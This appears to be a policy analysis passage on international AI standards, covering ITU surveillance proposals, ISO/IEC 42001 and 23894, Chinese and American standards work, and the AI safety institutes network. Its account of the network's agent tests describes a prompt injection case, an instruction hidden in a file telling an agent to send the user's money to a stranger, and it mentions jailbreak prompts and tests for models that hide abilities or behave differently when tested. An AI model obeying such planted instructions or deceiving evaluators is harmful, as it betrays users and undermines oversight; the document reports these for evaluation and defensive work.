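Western governments were most alarmed by Chinese companies' proposals at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU's full members are states, but companies can join its study groups and submit drafts. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance in cities and vehicles.

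According to the newspaper, the facial recognition draft recommended uses including police checks on people in public places and the matching of faces against a blacklist. It also listed race and skin colour among the features a database should store. Critics objected that the draft set policy in what was meant to be a technical specification. They also worried about its adoption in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, where governments often turn the ITU's voluntary standards into national policy because they lack the resources to write their own. Two months earlier, the United States had put Dahua on its export blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

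The facial recognition standard was still a draft when the story was published. The story's clearest example of an adopted standard was one from ZTE and China Telecom for street lights that can also carry video monitoring, which the ITU had approved in June 2019.

There is little public evidence that either text changed what any government bought. Chinese surveillance equipment was selling well without them. Steven Feldstein's September 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment listed Chinese companies as suppliers of AI surveillance technology in 63 countries. To show an effect, a researcher would need tenders or regulations that cite the ITU standard, and a comparison with what the same governments bought before. A standard might still have an effect later, by making existing practice look respectable or by shaping the next tender, but this is a prediction.

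The effect on Western policy is easier to see. The episode became a stock example in arguments for sending more diplomats and experts to standards meetings. Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, criticised European foreign ministries for joining talks about AI at the UN and the OECD but not taking part in AI standardisation, even though it affected human rights and trade. This is a form of the claim that rivalry brings attention, but the attention went to surveillance and human rights rather than the severe risks of frontier AI.

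### Europe's strategy of 2022

The European Commission published its own strategy in February 2022, subtitled "setting global standards in support of a resilient, green and digital EU single market". The Commission complained that other regions were taking the lead in international technical committees, on subjects such as facial recognition and lithium batteries, and promoting solutions at odds with European values.

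AI was not on the strategy's short list of urgent needs, which included vaccine production, hydrogen, low-carbon cement and the certification of chips. Its references to safety are mostly about product safety, which European standards have long covered. The stronger European push for AI safety standards came from the draft AI Act of April 2021. The draft relied on harmonised standards to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the Commission would have needed those standards even without competition from China.

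One reform did affect participation. The Commission wanted national standards bodies to take the key decisions when European organisations write standards at its request. The main target was ETSI, the telecoms standards institute, where companies vote directly and foreign multinationals had considerable weight. The change reduced the formal power of both Huawei and American companies but left them free to contribute technically.

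### Three accounts of cooperation and rivalry

Cihon wrote his report while this contest was taking shape, and he was hopeful that standards could help. He worried that countries competing for AI companies may neglect oversight, with no world regulator to stop them. But firms in many countries already follow the rules of international standards bodies. By 2017 nearly 40,000 organisations in 159 countries had certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. More than 360,000 certificates existed for ISO 14001, on environmental management, although certification can cost over $100,000 per site. So voluntary standards can spread an expensive practice around the world. Rivals who commit to the same standard also learn something about each other's conduct without having to publish their research, which Cihon thought could build trust.

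Cihon's argument depends on a distinction between network standards and enforced standards, which also separates 5G from AI safety tests. Network standards, such as Wi-Fi, spread because users need to connect, while enforced standards, which include most safety standards, need a regulator, a large customer or public pressure behind them. Cihon concedes that a standard on the safety of basic AI research would have no precedent, and that world trade rules, which help to spread product standards, would not cover it. He also admits that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. His figures are good evidence that management practices spread, but weaker evidence that rival states would accept limits on a technology they consider strategic, since neither information security management nor waste reduction requires a country to hold back.

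Cihon thought competition would both help and hurt. If one large country tries to shape international standards, the others have to follow or risk giving foreign companies the advantage, so AI researchers who wanted to work on standards would find governments willing to support them. But the work would become more politicised, as 5G had. He advised starting early, which hardly anyone had done by 2019. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. SC 42's trustworthiness group was drafting three reports, on the robustness of neural networks, on bias and on trustworthiness in general. Overall, international work concentrated on market efficiency and ethics. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still described the field this way, citing Cihon rather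 than a new survey.

In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) asks when rivals cooperate on AI standards. American and Chinese engineers readily collaborate on technical standards in transnational bodies, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards in international organisations. She explains this difference by the actors who make up each organisation, the issues they work on, and the "games" they play, meaning the strategic situation in which each side chooses. She calls her empirical analysis preliminary.

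The 5G case fits her account well, since companies with products to connect agreed on one specification. The ITU case fits it less well. The venue was intergovernmental and the dispute was over values, as she would expect, but companies had written the proposals. Governments also sometimes agree on ethics. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time, and the text is broad and voluntary, so this exception may mostly reflect how little the recommendation required of governments.

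A frontier AI safety standard would fall into more than one of her categories. Engineers could cooperate on the test method, but a threshold that stops a release is closer to the questions governments compete over.

Much also depends on whom the Chinese delegates answer to. In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, Zhu (2024) calls the Chinese approach "enterprise-led and state-guided", and rejects the common European picture of a government that commands and companies that obey. His main evidence is that research institutes and private companies drafted all the national AI standards then in force, most of them after 2021. He links this to a 2017 revision of the standardisation law that encouraged companies to take part. Microsoft and IBM contributed to the 2021 edition of CESI's white paper. A state-selected "national team" of 23 companies also offers smaller firms free data and software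 tools, which can turn a company's own methods into a standard in practice.

Authorship shows who wrote a standard, but not necessarily who decided what it says. In Zhu's own account, the state picks the national team, supports the committees and approves the final text, and a 2024 standard on generative AI took its list of risks directly from government rules. Still, if he is right, many of the Chinese experts who attend SC 42 are company engineers with commercial aims, the kind of people von Ingersleben-Seip expects to cooperate.

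Zhu is less convincing when he says that ISO and the IEC are losing importance to talks between Washington and Beijing. He cites new diplomatic contacts, including a first intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva. But SC 42 grew from 19 full members in 2018 to 49 by September 2025. Although membership does not prove influence, the growth suggests that states are not abandoning the committee.

### What the contest paid for

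The United States is the best place to look for evidence of whether competition brings resources, because Congress asked for an account. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, lists what the government had done since the 2019 plan. The European evidence is thinner. Ziegler (2019) wrote *ICT Standards and Ongoing Work at International Level in the AI Field* for an EU-funded project that had supported European experts in international standards work since January 2018, four years before the Commission's strategy.

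| New resource | Link to competition | Safety-related part |
|---|---|---|
| US government coordinator for AI standards | Direct: recommended in the 2019 plan for American leadership | Covers all AI standards |
| Working group of federal agencies, April 2021 | Direct: part of the coordinator's role | Covers all AI standards |
| Legal mandate for NIST to develop a voluntary AI risk framework, January 2021 | Partial: in a defence act that also promotes American leadership in AI | Substantial: safety is one of twelve properties the framework must define |
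| Year-long NIST study of China's role in standards bodies | Direct | None |
| Chinese national coordinating group for AI standards, January 2018 | Direct: part of a bid to lead in standards | One category among several |
| EU project supporting European experts, January 2018 | Partial: meant to strengthen Europe's presence | Cybersecurity, alongside cloud computing, 5G and data |

The risk framework mandate is the best evidence that competition helps safety standards. It gave NIST, a capable agency, a lasting legal duty on AI risk, and it was part of a law whose supporters cared about staying ahead. NIST also began research on explainability, bias, security, user trust and evaluation, and worked on a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems. It's hard to say how much of this would have happened without the competition, because interest in trustworthy AI was also growing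 in countries that weren't trying to lead the world in AI, and American officials had already asked for safety standards in 2016.

Appointing new coordinators did not bring in many new participants. When NIST's coordinator, Elham Tabassi, surveyed federal agencies, nearly all said that AI was relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources. This was little progress more than two years after a plan had called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement". The study of China's role, by contrast, had a detailed brief covering ten years of leadership posts, the quality of Chinese participation and ways to reduce Chinese influence. It might have led to better policy, but it would not have added engineers to the committees that draft standards.

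Neither the work NIST reported nor SC 42's early projects dealt with weapons misuse or loss of control of an AI system. Competition with China over standards therefore seems to have added very few experts or funded test programmes on severe risks before 2022. But it is hard to blame the competition for displacing such work, because almost none existed. OpenAI released GPT-3 only in mid-2020, and few people in standards bodies then thought a committee could test for dangerous capabilities.

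In this period, competition showed the first signs of harming participation in standards work, although China and the United States both stayed in SC 42. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, saw both China's growing role and an American overreaction to it as threats to the standards system. Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* similarly warns that government involvement can undermine the research-driven, bottom-up character that makes international standards useful. The separation had begun in the research that precedes standards. NIST told Congress that the United States was giving special attention to "like-minded countries" in that research. Test methods for frontier AI come from this early work, so Chinese experts could keep their seats in SC 42 and still not see a method until it arrived as a finished proposal.

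## 2018–2023: ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management standards

SC 42 kept writing AI standards while governments wrote strategies for influencing them. Two of its documents come closest to addressing the safety of AI systems. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. China and the United States belonged to the committee throughout, and both have since made 42001 a national standard. But neither document limits the capabilities a model may have, and a developer could probably comply with both without testing for dangerous capabilities.

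### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The text of 42001, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a bank with a chatbot to the developer of a frontier model. Its clause numbers and headings match those of other ISO management system standards, which lets a company that already holds a certificate for information security add AI to the same system. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements begin with clause 4:

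| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4 Context | Work out its role (developer, provider, user), whose expectations matter and which activities the system covers |
| 5 Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks, plan impact assessments, set objectives |
| 7 Support | Provide competent staff, communication and documents |
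| 8 Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments planned under clause 6 |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and keep improving |

Most of the safety content is in clause 6. The organisation first sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then designs an assessment process that should give consistent results when repeated. Staff identify risks, work out the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate a realistic likelihood where they can, and compare the result with the criteria. They then choose controls (measures that change a risk) and check them against a reference list in Annex A. A "statement of applicability" records which controls the organisation uses, which it leaves out and why. Designated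 managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

The standard uses a business definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. An organisation applying it looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. A note allows the organisation to use a definition from its own sector instead, such as the one in Guide 51, which concerns harm to people. A separate impact assessment covers how deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals and societies. That wording is broad enough to include weapons and cyberattacks, but the organisation decides which misuses are foreseeable.

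ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation that follows it to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, so its drafters could be specific when they wanted to be. They could have added a similar sentence requiring every developer to determine whether its models might help someone make a weapon, without having to agree on tests or numbers.

Annex A lists 38 controls, according to *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a guide by the consultancy RiskProfs. They cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation may leave out controls if it justifies the omission. Annex B, which takes up about half of the standard's 51 pages, explains how to put the controls into practice. The organisation must consider this advice but need not follow it.

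### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for help managing AI risks. That document applies ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. It contains guidance rather than requirements, so a company cannot be certified for following it.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison led by researchers at Oxford, is the fullest published account of how ISO/IEC 23894 relates to frontier AI. According to the paper, the standard makes top management accountable for risk and assigns oversight to a separate body. An organisation setting its risk criteria should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep the measurements consistent, and how to treat several risks that combine or follow one another. It should also review public information about comparable systems on the market. For highly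 uncertain events, the standard recommends using more than one method of analysis.

Much of this would suit frontier AI. For example, combined risks matter when a model can both find software flaws and act for hours without supervision. But ISO/IEC 23894 describes how to look for risks without naming the severe ones, and it covers methods only in general terms. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so the first review of both documents is due in 2028.

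### Three years of drafting and two national adoptions

National bodies voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), between 6 October and 1 December 2023. This was three years after SC 42 approved the project. ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December. No public evidence suggests that a political dispute caused the slow pace.

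The published text of ISO/IEC 42001 does not name the people or countries that drafted it. DIN's *Information technology*, a German project page, names only the responsible group, SC 42's working group on foundational standards. The text does show some American influence, since a note on the roles of AI organisations refers readers to NIST's AI risk management framework. NIST also mapped its framework onto the final draft, for instance matching its guidance on risk tolerance with the clauses on risk assessment and treatment.

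Less than three years after Congress ordered the NIST framework, an international committee with Chinese members was citing it, which is a small but traceable benefit of competition. However, the committee used the framework's description of roles and life cycles, which has little to do with severe risks.

Chinese authorities began work on a national edition a year before 42001 appeared. The record of their project, *Artificial intelligence—Management system*, dates from 30 December 2022. The resulting standard, China National Standardization Administration's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), took effect on 28 November 2024 and is voluntary. The American edition, INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024), and a Singapore edition also came out in 2024, both identical to 42001. Standards Australia (2024) announced its adoption in February of that year. Europe, where the AI Act complicates the use of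 ISO texts, was slower. The Slovenian edition of the European version, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), dates from May 2026.

China and the United States now have the same AI management standard. In the United States, officials of the national accreditation board promoted it as a global standard for organisations of every size and industry; Bissell and Kolberg (2024), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, even called it the most widely anticipated standard in decades. But adoption required little of either government, because each organisation sets its own limits under 42001 and neither country had to accept a restriction on its leading developers.

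### China's mirror committee

China prepares its work in SC 42 through a national counterpart, or mirror committee, called SAC/TC28/SC42. CESI, the industry ministry's standards institute, runs the committee's secretariat. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counts 62 expert members, 602 company members and 27 working groups in the committee. It also counts 106 Chinese experts registered in SC 42 itself, about one in eight of the international total. Of those 106, 23 joined in 2024.

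By December 2025 Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 standards and were leading five more, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Neither 42001 nor 23894 is among them. Two of the eleven concern risk: a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, and a draft on addressing risks in generative AI. The others cover topics such as data quality, computing devices and efficient training. SESEC also credits Chinese experts with two convenor posts, for data and for computational approaches. SC 42's plan from three months earlier lists only one Chinese nomination, so the difference may reflect a new appointment or a different way of counting.

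The committee's domestic work is even more commercial. Ten of the twelve working groups it added in 2024 serve particular industries. Its latest priorities include protocols that let AI agents communicate, grades for how "intelligent" televisions and earphones are, and a model for rating how far companies have adopted AI. This is partly because the cybersecurity committee, TC260, produces much of China's guidance on AI safety.

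China adopted 42001 but treated 23894 differently. In October 2025 it published its own standard, GB/T 46347-2025, for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk. SESEC notes that the standard's description of the risk process draws on 23894, while the grading of risk levels and a method for scoring products are Chinese additions. These make the Chinese text more exact than 23894 on some points. A committee of several dozen countries would probably have trouble agreeing on a scoring method even if none of them were rivals, so the difference does not show that American delegates kept such detail out of 23894.

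### A frontier developer seeks a certificate

Suppose a developer trains a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. The developer wants a 42001 certificate to show corporate customers.

The developer first chooses a scope that includes the service through which businesses use its models but leaves out the research division that trains them. The standard allows this if the scope is documented, and narrow certificates are normal. Red Hat, for example, announced one for a single product, OpenShift AI. The auditor will therefore have no reason to examine how the developer's own researchers use the model before release.

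Within that scope, the developer writes its risk criteria. For cyberattacks, it decides that a model that takes full control of a defended test network in at least 15 of 20 attempts is too dangerous to release. Its staff run the test, and the model succeeds 12 times. They record the result, rate the risk as acceptable and add a filter for suspicious requests. A vice-president approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

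In the first stage of the audit, the auditor reads the documents, including the statement of applicability. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* quotes a company executive who says they regularly see a strong AI policy alongside a statement that marks half of Annex A "not applicable" without evidence. SureCloud sells compliance software and help with this process, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. In the second stage, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether they follow the written process. This developer's staff do, so it gets its certificate.

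The hypothetical cyberattack standard described earlier put the threshold at 2 successes in 20 attempts. The model exceeded that six times over, but 42001 gives the auditor no basis for objecting. The same is true of other matters central to frontier safety:

| Subject | What the auditor can check | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability thresholds | Written risk criteria exist, and staff compare results with them | Which capabilities to measure, and how much is too much |
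| Tests for deception | Staff follow the assessment process | Whether to look for a model that hides its abilities or behaves differently during tests |
| Protection of model weights | Security controls address the risks the developer identified | How strong the protection must be, for instance against a foreign intelligence service |
| Halting development | A designated manager accepted the remaining risk | Whether any level of risk requires a halt |

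(Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

The certificate would still be useful, because an auditor can hold the developer to rules that it has written into its own management system. If the developer includes its frontier safety framework, and the framework requires a deception test before each release, the auditor can record a failure when staff skip the test. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires internal audits, which the frameworks often neglect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and seven got zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

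This only works if the promises are firm. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken such a commitment.

### What the standards and the frameworks each lack

The Oxford-led comparison examined what standards and frontier safety frameworks could learn from each other. It covered the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were among the longest established. It compared them, stage by stage of the risk management process, with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. It did not examine 42001 in detail because that standard covers how an organisation runs its processes overall, so the findings apply more directly to 23894 than to the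 certification example.

The frameworks contain several things that the standards rarely or never include. Developers set capability thresholds and link them to safeguards. Some first run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous capability, and run a full evaluation only if they find any. Some give the model extra tools during testing to measure what a determined user could do with it. The frameworks also provide for testing by outsiders and, in some cases, for reporting serious incidents. Safeguards such as misuse filters and staged release seldom appear in ISO/IEC 23894.

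The standards were stronger than the frameworks on reasoning. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave their definition of risk unstated, rarely justify their thresholds and do not explain what a test result implies about the likelihood or severity of harm. In aviation, by contrast, regulators accept fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer in the example knows its model won 12 times out of 20 but has no estimate of how many serious attacks releasing the model would lead to. The frameworks also concentrate on risks their authors have already listed, whereas the standards describe how to search for new ones.

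The comparison ends with recommendations for future standards. One is that developers state in advance which results would lead them to strengthen safeguards, withhold a model or stop development. Another is that they assess risk both before and after adding safeguards. A committee could turn most of the recommendations into requirements without specifying any numbers.

The frameworks are an unfinished version of the safety content that SC 42 left out. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria, and the median framework got 18 per cent and the best, Anthropic's, 34 per cent. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept, and measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research still to be done. The scores measure written commitments, so companies' actual practice could be better or worse.

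*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* examines why such gaps persist. It reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of what people already agree on. It also identifies who should work on each problem. It concludes that 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task.

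One conflict concerns clause 4 of 42001, under which an organisation works out whether it is a developer, a provider or a user. A frontier company may be all three, and its customers may retrain its model and build it into products the frontier company never sees. The study found little guidance on how to divide responsibility between these companies.

Another problem with the risk criteria is that many developers measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds compared with a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If every company compares itself with the others, total risk can keep rising while each new model looks acceptable. Commercial rivalry could cause this without government involvement. ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't prevent it, because a developer could adopt "no more dangerous than our competitors' models" as its criterion and apply it consistently.

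These three studies have overlapping authors, so their agreement counts for less than that of three independent teams. Ziosi is the first author of both Oxford-led papers, and several staff of the non-profit SaferAI worked on the scoring study and on one or both of the others. All three studies relied on documents and published literature, which can show what a standard omits but not why its drafters omitted it.

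### Did rivalry crowd out the safety content?

Rivalry with China could have kept severe risks out of ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 only if political opposition defeated a proposal to include them, or if the people who would have written that material were occupied with the rivalry. There is no public sign of either. SC 42 keeps its drafts and comments private, so a defeated proposal could have gone unnoticed, but other explanations account for most of the omission.

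The management system format explains much of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, dates from 2005, long before anyone described AI standards as a contest with China. It too requires companies to assess their own risks and choose their own controls, and it does not set how strong their encryption must be. Once SC 42 had decided to write a management system standard for every kind of organisation, it was unlikely to include a threshold for cyberattack skills.

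The drafters also worked too early to borrow from companies' frontier safety frameworks. SC 42 approved the project four months after OpenAI released GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in the last months of 2023, when the text of 42001 was almost final, and most other companies followed after a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Unsettled science is only a partial explanation. It is a good reason not to fix a number, such as 2 successes in 20 attempts, in an international standard. But a standard doesn't need scientific consensus to require that a developer set a threshold, justify it and test against it before release. *Open Problems* lists seven problems with defining the scope and objectives of risk management, and it classes four as failures of implementation, three as conflicts with established practice and none as a lack of consensus.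 Science probably matters more at later stages, when someone has to turn test results into estimates of harm.

The clearest sign of rivalry comes from after 2023. China leads SC 42's project on risks in generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568. In December 2025, China's mirror committee discussed a national standard on the same subject. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, had based it on the framework of the ISO draft, but expected to change the technical content so much that it would not count as an adoption. SESEC reports that many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish it before the ISO version to gain a first-mover advantage. This hurry may produce two different standards where one might have been enough. But China's wish to lead international projects probably also helped put the subject on SC 42's agenda.

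The shortage of frontier safety experts is the hardest explanation to test. Cihon's count of leading AI organisations on national committees dates from 2019, and there is no similar count for the years when SC 42 drafted 42001. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023, while the final ballot was under way, so government testers could not have contributed earlier. Competition might have brought in safety experts sooner if governments had rewarded their participation. But the 2024 guidelines from China's industry ministry for the mirror committee set a target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026, and a standard counts equally towards that total whether it covers training efficiency or loss of control.

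## 2023–2025: Safety institutes and standards work among allies

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on frontier AI, at Bletchley Park. China took part in the summit, which dealt with severe harm from the most capable models, a subject SC 42 had left out. A year later, nine countries and the EU, but not China, set up a network to develop ways of testing such models. The network published its first guidance sooner than ISO would probably have finished a standard. But that guidance covers fairly simple automated tests and omits the methods that matter most for severe risks.

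### From Bletchley to San Francisco

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit as controversial. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes at the summit. The British institute planned, for instance, to test whether a model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack.

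Fewer governments signed the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. China attended but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, whose signatories were the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promised to promote international standards, and an annexed statement of intent covered cooperation on safety science. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed separate commitments in which developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks.

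The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the statement of intent, according to its mission statement (2024). Institutes and government offices from ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Kenya joined, but Germany and Italy did not do so in their own right. Neither Kenya nor Singapore has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so the network is an "allied venue" only in the loose sense that its members are on good terms with the United States and China is not a member.

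Britain built its institute out of concern about frontier risks and wanted China included in the discussions, so competition with China should not be credited for the institutes themselves. Competition seems to matter more for keeping the United States involved. When the network published its first points of agreement in February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explained why CAISI, the successor to the American institute with a mandate for standards and innovation, still took part. One stated aim was to "counter authoritarian influence", which gave an administration sceptical of AI safety a reason to stay in a body that works on testing.

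After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its ten members stayed the same. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

### The joint tests

After a pilot around the time of the launch, the network ran two larger joint exercises. Singapore led one on languages, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including French and Telugu. They translated 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a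 model out of its safeguards). They then gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its judgements.

Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results in every language. The models handled jailbreaks worst and requests to violate intellectual property best. In several languages, including Mandarin, Malay and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. The judging model was useful as a first check but unreliable on subtle cases. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative because they rest on one run per language and few annotators.

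The other exercise tested agents, meaning models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore's strand had 158 tasks, half on each risk, and used simulated tools so that the agents' actions could do no harm outside the test. In one kind of task, the testers openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In another, they asked for something innocent, such as reading a file, but hid an instruction in the file to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed this kind of task if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the innocent request.

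Seah and colleagues treat the scores as secondary because agent testing is so new. They were mainly interested in problems of method, some quite basic, such as how much of a tool's code to translate when the task is in Korean. They also applied what the institutes had learned from the language exercise. For example, they used two judging models instead of one, and annotators recorded whether an agent's stated reasoning matched what it did.

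These exercises gave the institutes practice in running the same test in different places, which any shared standard would require. Australia and Japan repeated parts of the language test on their own systems, and France and Korea ran variations of the agent test. But only the cybersecurity strand covered something close to the subject of a frontier AI safety standard, and neither report names the United States, which founded the network, as a participant.

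### Guidance, but no formal standard

The San Diego meeting produced the eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists them. Members agreed that evaluators should first decide what they are measuring, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and include estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled how flexible report templates should be, or whether a test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, without which it is hard to justify a threshold.

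In July, the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how outside evaluators can choose an existing test, check that it measures the right thing and compare automated marking with human judgement. The part most useful for safety covers capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability before scoring it. Because refusals can hide what a model can do, the guide lets evaluators adjust the prompts over several runs if they record each change and its effect.

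Someone writing the hypothetical cyberattack standard described earlier could use that procedure but little else from the guide. The guide excludes tests of agents, so it doesn't cover a model that breaks into a network by itself. It also excludes attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't (the usual method for weapons risks), and tests of how a model tends to behave, which would include tests for deception. It doesn't explain how to interpret results either. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

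None of these methods appears to have become a formal standard. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the July document as guidance, and there is no public sign that the network has submitted it to SC 42 or another standards body. Similar advice could still reach ISO through ANSI, though as an American proposal rather than one from ten members. The network's guide draws heavily on a NIST document about automated tests, and according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a group convened by NIST will write "zero drafts" of testing standards, which are early texts for private standards bodies to develop.

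### Three models of membership

A policy paper from Oxford had considered where such methods should go before the network existed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that safety institutes suit standards work because they have technical experts, government backing and good contacts with developers. It compares three possible memberships by responsiveness (how fast the group can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether those affected take part and accept the result) and expertise:

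| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Management processes, testing and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, interfaces | Shared methods for interpretability |

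Under the first model, the institutes would write standards, though most lacked the mandate and the staff to do so. According to the paper, a small group of like-minded governments would probably agree quickly on how much risk to accept. They could later submit the standards to SC 42, and other countries might copy the standards in the meantime.

The model for cooperation with China is meant to build trust. If each side knows how the other would respond to a serious incident, both have a safety baseline, even if they agree on little else. The paper concedes that China might not want to join a forum full of American partners, and suggests that the American institute could instead negotiate directly with a Chinese counterpart. It identifies American suspicion of China's role in standards as the main obstacle.

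Institutes would have the smallest role in SC 42, where they would advise their national bodies and perhaps send experts to working groups. The paper rates SC 42's expertise as low because its members are general standards organisations, which depend on domestic companies for advice and are open to capture by them, so even this small role could make a difference.

The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements, and some of the matches are doubtful. It assigns interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to the slowest and least expert group, although it cites NIST's view that the subject needs more basic research. The choice of group for thresholds is a bigger problem. Allies might well find it easiest to agree on thresholds, but a model's danger doesn't depend on where its developer is based. A threshold that binds only the Seoul signatories would protect them less, because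 it leaves out the leading developers in China and gives companies at home an argument against accepting it.

### The case for working among allies

The network issued its first guidance 20 months after its launch, compared with 38 months for ISO/IEC 42001. This supports the paper's rating on speed, but the network had an easier task because its guide contains no requirements that an auditor could check and leaves the hardest tests for later. A better comparison would be how long each venue takes to agree on a capability threshold, but neither has agreed on one.

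A small group is also vulnerable to political change in its leading member. Singer and colleagues report that the founding director of the American institute resigned soon after the change of president in 2025. The United States had committed $11 million to the network and planned to send $3.8 million of it through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. One election would probably matter less in SC 42, where dozens of countries share the work.

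The argument from trust is that allies will show each other models and findings they would never show a rival. Events in 2024 seemed to support this. In April, Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute examine models before release. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the two companies.

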